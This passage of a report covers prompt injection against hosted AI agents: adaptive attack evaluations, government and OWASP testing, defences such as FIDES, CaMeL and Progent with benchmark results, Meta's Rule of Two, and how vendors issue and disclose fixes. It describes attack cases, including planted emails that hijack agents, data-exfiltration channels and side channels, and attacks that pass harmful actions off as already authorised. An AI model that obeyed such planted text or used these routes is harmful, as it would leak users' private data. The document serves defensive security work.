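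An automated attacker normally sees how the target responds and uses that to improve its next attempt. Someone who plants text in a public form gets no such feedback, but they can often buy the same product and rehearse on it, so a test that gives the attacker feedback is often realistic. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in their test set, which is sensible for any widely sold platform.

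An automated search that finds no attacks is hard to interpret, because the agent may be secure or the search may have been poor. Testers can check by running the same search on a copy of the agent with the defence turned off. If it finds nothing there either, its failure against the defended copy is little evidence that the defence works.

The attacker should also know which defence it faces. Narisetty and colleagues recount that in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of those defences had recorded almost no successful attacks. In their own tests on a small Qwen model, Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls, reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack tailored to Progent was no more successful, at 2.6%.

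The result was encouraging for a control that doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording. But the team tried only one handwritten attack template on one weak model, and acknowledges that it hasn't tested a stronger, computer-optimised attack. The failure of one adapted attack is much weaker evidence than a long search that found no successful attack.

### Government evaluations and OWASP's guidance

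NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its hijacking evaluations on the public *AgentDojo* tests. CAISI fixed bugs in them and added malicious tasks such as running an untrusted program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. It has published its improved version for others to use.

CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks against Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments, although they weren't written for them.

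That model dates from October 2024, so the rates are out of date. The comparison is still a good reason to write new attacks after each model upgrade. The model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so a customer who reran only those would have seen an improvement and missed its weakness to new attacks.

CAISI also helped analyse the public competition in which all 13 of the leading models tested failed at least once. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Testers should therefore develop attacks against the most resistant model available. The analysis also found that more capable models weren't consistently more secure, which is another reason to retest after an upgrade. In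 January 2026, NIST was still gathering information on how organisations secure their agents (Federal Register, 2026).

OWASP has several overlapping guides. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 of the AI Testing Guide came out in November 2025. It has separate tests for direct and indirect injection. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, sets out eight phases from planning to remediation, including one for persistence. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), published on 10 November, is for people who build and defend agents. *AI security testing* is the best place to start when testing a fix because it gives concrete steps for planted documents, tool calls and repeated runs.

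### Who can run which tests

| Tester | What it can test | What it can't see or reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Customer that built the agent | Its own inputs, permissions, approval settings and the final outcome | Which hosted filter or model stopped an attack |
| Platform vendor | Each filter separately, background services and related products | Every combination of tools and data that customers create |
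| Model developer | The model's resistance across many tasks | The software and permissions that a platform adds |
| Outside researcher | Public products and replicas | The vendor's change and most customers' settings |

A customer can make an isolated copy of its agent but not of the vendor's platform, so its tests still pass through the vendor's live filters. The customer should therefore check the vendor's rules for security testing before it starts. If an attack fails, the customer can't tell whether a classifier recognised the text, the model ignored it or the software refused the action. Zenity also had to guess what was blocking the Copilot Studio email attack after Microsoft's fix.

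A customer sees the same outcome whichever protection stops an attack, but the vendor can find out which one did by turning off one at a time in its own test environment. If an attack fails only when the classifier is on, the fix probably depends on wording, and most of the remaining testing should go to new wordings. If the attack fails even when the classifier is off and the model follows the planted text, a limit on the agent's tools must have stopped it.

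Vendors are also the only ones who can check every related product and background service, such as the software that processed Copilot's generated files. But they can't predict every agent that customers will build. A platform may pass all its vendor's tests and still let a customer connect a public form to private records and an unrestricted email tool. Customers have to test such combinations themselves, and they can repeat a few tests every week in case the vendor changes something without telling them.

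Organisations without the staff for this can pay a security firm. OWASP publishes criteria for judging firms that sell AI red-teaming services or tools. The press release that mentions these criteria also lists Capsule, which found ShareLeak and PipeLeak, as a new sponsor of the OWASP project (OWASP, 2026). The sponsorship doesn't make the criteria wrong, but a buyer should still ask a firm for evidence of which channels it tested, how many times it ran each attack and which routes it didn't try, since a sales presentation may leave this out.

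## Fixes that cover more than one channel, and how vendors issue them

Tests like the furniture company's show a vendor which of the 24 routes are open. The vendor can close them one at a time or change something they all depend on. Vendors and researchers disagree about whether to change the model, the agent's permissions or the customer's settings, or to have a person approve the agent's actions.

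### Four views of a good fix

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes the case for protecting the agent in its Atlas browser by improving the model and patching fast. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it for injections that worked. This attacker can test a draft injection on a simulator and see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before criminals do. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. When OpenAI finds attacks, it trains a new version of the agent's model against them and adjusts the safeguards around it.

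This approach suits a browser agent, which has to read almost anything and act on much of it. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. One reason to agree is that an email that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands of others, whereas people differ in what fools them. Attacks are also getting harder to detect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so they may contain no suspicious phrase.

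Microsoft's researchers assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and want to limit the resulting damage. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of an injection or its own mistake. On this view, a good fix is software that refuses certain actions once the agent has read untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues support this view by pointing to SQL injection, which programmers solved by using parameterised queries rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

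Supporters of human approval point out that some useful agents need to read strangers' messages, open private records and send replies. A person can judge whether a particular reply makes sense. Microsoft's researchers object that approval scales poorly, makes people less vigilant and removes the autonomy that made the agent useful.

The argument for leaving configuration to customers is that they know who needs access to what. A vendor can't know who at the furniture company should see order histories. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the platform's operator responsible for securing the service and keeping customers' data apart, while the customer decides what data an agent may reach, what it may do and when it needs approval. But the vendor still chooses the defaults, and the default was the problem with Agentforce's email approvals.

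OpenAI argues for hardening the model but also recommends limits outside it. In the same guide, it calls instructions alone a weak defence and advises customers to check that untrusted content can't authorise sensitive actions. The two approaches conflict mainly when a vendor offers a better model as a substitute for a limit.

### Labels that record where text came from

Information-flow control is an established security technique that tracks data as it moves through a program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. It works in three steps:

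1. **Label.** Software marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and lists who may read it.
2. **Propagate.** Anything derived from several pieces of data takes the strictest combination of their labels. A summary that draws on one untrusted email is itself untrusted.
3. **Check.** Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

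The second step means that only people allowed to read both $x$ and $y$ may read something derived from them:

$$\text{readers}(x,y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

The third step can apply two rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. And data $x$ may go to a set of recipients $S$ only if

$$S \subseteq \text{readers}(x)$$

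Microsoft illustrates the second rule with an employee, Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent Alex unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about them. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so the software won't let the agent send it to Marco without asking. The software doesn't need to determine whether Marco is an attacker or just curious.

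An attacker can't change the labels by rewording the text, though rewording can change an injection classifier's result. The labels also work for every input channel, provided that someone has labelled each channel correctly.

### One gate for outgoing requests

A check protects only the requests that pass through it. Security engineers call this kind of check a reference monitor, and Narisetty and colleagues list three requirements from the 1970s for such a monitor. The software must apply it to every request, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

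Microsoft's list of permitted image sources failed the first requirement in ReLeak because it covered only the browser's requests. An agent-building platform could instead send emails, image requests, link previews, saved files, sandbox traffic and DNS lookups through one shared gate.

Microsoft suggests treating links to sites that aren't on the gate's list of destinations as public channels, which private data can't enter. A listed service that fetches outside addresses, as Teams and Bing did, should count as public too. Otherwise the gate would allow a request to a trusted service that then passes the data to an attacker.

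### Planning without reading

Labels alone would make the sales agent almost useless, because the first comment from a stranger would turn its whole context window untrusted. Researchers have therefore built on an idea of Willison's and split the work between two models. One plans and has tools but doesn't see untrusted text, while the other, which is quarantined, reads that text but has no tools.

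CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies this strictly. Its planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks it before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planner has to know the format of every tool's results, because it writes the code that reads them before seeing any. Developers therefore have to add those formats to the tools' descriptions.

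FIDES lets the planner work one step at a time. It replaces untrusted text with a variable name, such as "comment 1", which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The planner can also query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to an item on a list. An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which leaves little room for an instruction.

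Suppose a visitor to the furniture company's site asks about the price of desks, and adds a request for another customer's order history. With FIDES and a suitable policy, the agent would handle the enquiry like this:

1. The software labels the comment untrusted, lists the visitor and the company's staff as its readers, and hides it in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model which of six categories the enquiry belongs to. The answer, "price", carries less than three bits.
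3. The planner fetches the public price list. It never sees the request for order history, so it has no reason to look any up.
4. The quarantined model drafts a reply from the comment and the price list. The planted text might distort the draft, but this model can't open any records.
5. The planner asks to email the draft to the visitor. The gate allows it, because the visitor may read everything the draft is based on.

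If the planner fetched the other customer's history anyway, the history's label would name only that customer and the staff, so the gate would block it from being sent to the visitor by email, image, link or saved file. The same rule therefore covers all 24 theft routes, as long as the labels are correct and every request goes through the gate.

A strict policy might allow only email addresses from a trusted source, but that would block replies to the visitor, who typed the address into a public form. The company would have to allow replies to that address while sending order histories only to the address on the customer's record. The gate would also block the innocent request to copy in a colleague, unless an employee approved it.

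### Evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo*'s 97 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text alone did not stop every injection. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
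|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, security reduced the agent's task completion from 84% to 50%. The drop was larger when the checks were added to an ordinary agent. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the agent had to read data before it could decide what to do, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A more capable model recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

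The perfect security score depends on two choices by the team. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one of *AgentDojo*'s attacks used it, so no attack could succeed because a field was wrongly labelled trusted. They also didn't count as successes three attacks that *AgentDojo* had recorded as successful against FIDES, because they judged that these weren't real violations of the policy. The test shows that the gate enforced its policy against these attacks, but not that a company would write the right policy.

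Results for CaMeL vary widely. According to its developers' figures, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack covered by its threat model succeeded. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran the tests with CaMeL's policy checks on, it again blocked every attack, but the share of tasks it completed fell sharply. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

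Those reruns also exposed a weakness in separating planning from reading. One task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. This meant that whoever wrote the file controlled the agent, and only the policy checks could prevent that.

*CapLite* (2026) compared several defences on small models.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
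|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | About 29% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | About 29% | 17,100 |

CaMeL's figure of 20 is out of 13,935 attempts. An agent with no defence used 28,000 tokens per run. CapLite's developers ran this comparison, so their system's lead needs independent confirmation. In the other rows, as in the FIDES test, agents whose defences stopped more attacks completed fewer tasks.

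The cost also depends on the type of task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Using the paid models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. The agent with FIDES read nearly 29 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### An attacker who knows the rules

These tests mostly used attacks that existed before the defence. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive evaluation of Progent, which uses rules to limit an agent's tool calls. A deterministic check applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them after reading a tool's results. The team attacked that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

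The small model Qwen2.5-7B was used both as the agent and to write the rules. The study paired eight user tasks from each of three *AgentDojo* environments with every attack, and the whole study was run three times.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |

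Progent stopped most attacks but let through more than one in ten of the standard attacks in Slack. It also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The office results don't show whether Progent helps, because the small model ignored the planted text even without a defence.

The adaptive attack probably did poorly in Slack because its milder wording worked more often on the rule-writing model but less often on the agent. A better attack might work on both. The team tested neither CaMeL nor FIDES, and describes its results as preliminary. The team works at LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools based on the same kind of defence.

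### What a working gate can miss

A gate can enforce its policy perfectly and still allow harm. The simplest cause is a missing label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers, which treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. A developer who forgot to label a search field would leave it unprotected without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be a better default, because a wrongly blocked request is much easier to notice than a leak.

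Labels can also be too strict. In the same release, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. If an agent reads a stranger's comment early in a long run, the checks could block its tools hours later during unrelated work. Developers who tire of this may turn the checks off.

Some leaks, known as side channels, don't involve sending private data. FIDES's rule about readers would have let through ZombieAgent's prebuilt web addresses, which contained nothing private. Its other rule would have stopped the attack if opening a web page counted as a consequential action, because an untrusted email had influenced the agent's choice. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels against their own system.

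An attacker can also do harm using permitted actions. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices and notices a software subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and amount are within its limits, so it can pay, although nobody authorised it to renew a contract. An attacker could steer an agent into a similar mistake. Allowed steps can also combine to cause harm, which *SoK* (2026) lists among CaMeL's limitations. No gate on actions can correct a false summary or a refund based on a buyer's false figure, as in the Amazon study of task tampering.

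### Meta's Rule of Two

FIDES requires developers to label data and write policies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a team can apply while designing an agent. Within one session, the agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

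An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions, but C also includes changing records, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

The sales agent has all three properties. The company can't remove A without closing its enquiry form. If it removed B, the agent could still answer general questions about desks but couldn't see any customer records. To remove C, the company could have the agent write drafts for employees to send. It could also use two agents, one for public enquiries and another for signed-in customers.

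Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair to another during a session. For instance, it could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But any planted text it found on the web would still be in its context window, so it would also have to lose the ability to change internal records.

The rule is easy to misapply. Meta suggests that an email agent could avoid property A by reading messages only from trusted senders such as close friends. But a friend can forward a stranger's text, and in Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word the harmful instructions came from an ordinary internal report. Stored memory causes a similar problem, because a new session may start with text that an attacker planted in an old one. If several agents work together, developers have to count the properties of the whole group, as in the ServiceNow case, where one agent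 could read customer records and another could send email.

Meta also acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give false answers, and that a user can approve a harmful action without checking it. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to giving agents as few permissions as possible. The rule is most useful for showing early that a design needs another control.

### When to ask a person

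Human approval protects against injection through any channel if the person understands the request and has time to check it. Microsoft's researchers don't report how quickly frequent requests make people less vigilant. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also questions how far users are willing and able to intervene.

Asking employees for approval less often should help. Suppose the furniture company receives 200 enquiries a day. If the agent needs approval for every reply, employees will probably approve most of them without checking. If it needs approval only for replies that would give someone information they couldn't already see, there might be ten a day, and employees could compare those ten addresses with the customer records.

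The request also has to show what will happen. OpenAI's guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected data and the destination. Microsoft suggests showing where untrusted data came from and who would gain access. An employee can check almost nothing if the request only says "Send email?", but can easily spot the problem if it says "Send Customer A's order history to an address not on her record?"

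Approval can come too late, because by the time an employee refuses to send an email, the agent has already read the private records and may be able to leak them through another permitted route. Approval must also cover every action that would have the same effect, but Copilot Cowork didn't require it for messages that the agent addressed to its own user.

### Can anyone patch prompt injection?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges to carry out a request for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that they can't remove the risk from a language model, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

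OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP also warns that a model used to screen for injections can itself be injected. OpenAI considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

These are well-reasoned forecasts, but nobody has proved that future models can't separate instructions from data. Even if the forecasts are right about the model, it may still be possible to make a particular action safe. David C himself recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. The sales agent shows that some actions are much easier to make safe than others.

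| Action | Rule that software can enforce | What a fooled model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Send an order history | Only to the address on that customer's record | Send customers their own history when they didn't ask |
| Change a delivery address | Only after the customer confirms, using contact details already on file | Bother customers with needless requests |
| Quote a price | Copy the figure from the price list | Quote for the wrong desk |
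| Summarise a complaint | None that guarantees accuracy | Give staff a false account |

For the first two actions, the company can make the serious harm impossible even if the model follows every planted comment. The last action has no such protection, so the company has to accept some false summaries or have employees read the complaints. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

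This distinction also matters when a vendor announces a fix. Customers can test a specific claim, such as "Agents can no longer email a customer's records to an address outside that customer's account," but nobody should believe a vendor that claims to have fixed prompt injection.

Restricting an agent to safe actions makes it less capable. The news site The Record reports that David C mentioned one possible solution whose author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Such limits would hurt a vendor selling a general-purpose assistant more than a company whose agent answers questions about desks.

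### Issuing a fix that reaches the variants

A vendor can block the reported attack the same day, then keep the case open while it works on the part of the system that the variants share. After a form-to-email attack, for example, it might first update a classifier, then add a rule to the gate that limits where customer records can go. If it treats the classifier update as the whole fix, variants of the attack may still work.

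The vendor should then search for the same weakness in related products. After Reprompt, this would have meant checking every Copilot product that accepted text from a link, including the enterprise search that SearchLeak later attacked. New features need the same check. OpenAI's guide advises customers to keep new actions switched off until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed them. Vendors could do the same with their own releases, for example by blocking a new code sandbox from the internet until someone has tested its restrictions.

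Safe defaults, such as the email confirmation that Salesforce eventually turned on, protect customers who never read about the flaw. Microsoft's fix for Copilot in Outlook depended on an optional setting, so an organisation could have wrongly assumed it was protected. If a fix depends on a setting, the vendor should turn the setting on or tell each affected customer that it is off.

An advisory should list the channels the fix covers. For the furniture company, a useful one might read: "Agents can no longer send order histories to addresses outside the customer's record. This applies to text from forms, emails and documents. We have not tested stored memory." Few of the published notices on the disclosed cases give nearly this much detail.

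Vendors can reasonably object that a list of covered channels helps attackers find the others. They can reduce this risk by closing the known routes first, as Microsoft did before Cato published ReLeak, and by leaving out attack text. Customers need to know about an open route if they can switch it off themselves, so keeping quiet makes most sense when only the vendor can act.

When a variant works, the vendor should link it to the original case. Microsoft was right to open a second case when Måløy got past its first change to Copilot for Word, but a vendor that records each variant as a separate flaw can appear to have made a series of successful fixes when the problem never went away. Linking the cases would show how long customers were exposed. Vendors can also find variants in their logs before anyone reports them. David C recommends investigating failed tool calls, because attackers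 usually have to refine an attack before it works.

### CVE records for software that nobody installs

The CVE register works best for software that customers install. An administrator looks up the affected versions, compares them with the installed one and applies an update. A hosted agent has no version the customer can check, and a fix usually reaches everyone at once. The customer still has to look for past theft, check any relevant settings and decide whether to keep trusting the product.

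The records offer little help with these. ShareLeak's entry doesn't mention the form the attack came through, so a customer who read only the entry wouldn't know which agents to investigate. A useful record for a hosted agent would list the input and exfiltration channels, the dates the flaw was present and any signs the attack leaves in customers' logs.

Counting CVEs is also a poor way to compare products. SearchLeak relied on three weaknesses but received one CVE. ReLeak's three ways of sending data out received three CVEs, even though all of them began with a planted email. Some dangerous agents may receive none, because the danger comes from the customer's choice of tools and the vendor considers the product to be working as designed.

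Even so, flaws in hosted agents should have CVE records. A CVE number gives researchers, customers and journalists a common name for a flaw and makes it harder for the vendor to fix it without anyone noticing. But the record can't replace an advisory that explains what the fix covers.

### The EU's reporting duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They have 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must also inform affected users.

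Whether the Act covers a hosted agent depends on how the vendor supplies it. The Act covers a manufacturer's remote data processing if a product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. It therefore seems likely to cover Copilot in desktop Word, because Word is installed software and Copilot's servers provide one of its functions. It probably doesn't cover a standalone platform that customers use only through a browser. The EU's NIS2 Directive separately requires cloud providers to report significant incidents.

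Even for products within the Act, the reporting duty would probably not have applied to most of the disclosed cases. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, and the published accounts describe researchers' tests with no known victims. A vendor that was shown a working attack could take eight months to fix the vulnerability without having to report it under this duty, if it found no sign of malicious use.

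The Act's wider requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including a description, the affected product and the severity. This would help with cases like the Word attack, which had no public notice. But a manufacturer could meet the requirement by describing the reported attack, without telling customers which other channels the fix covers.
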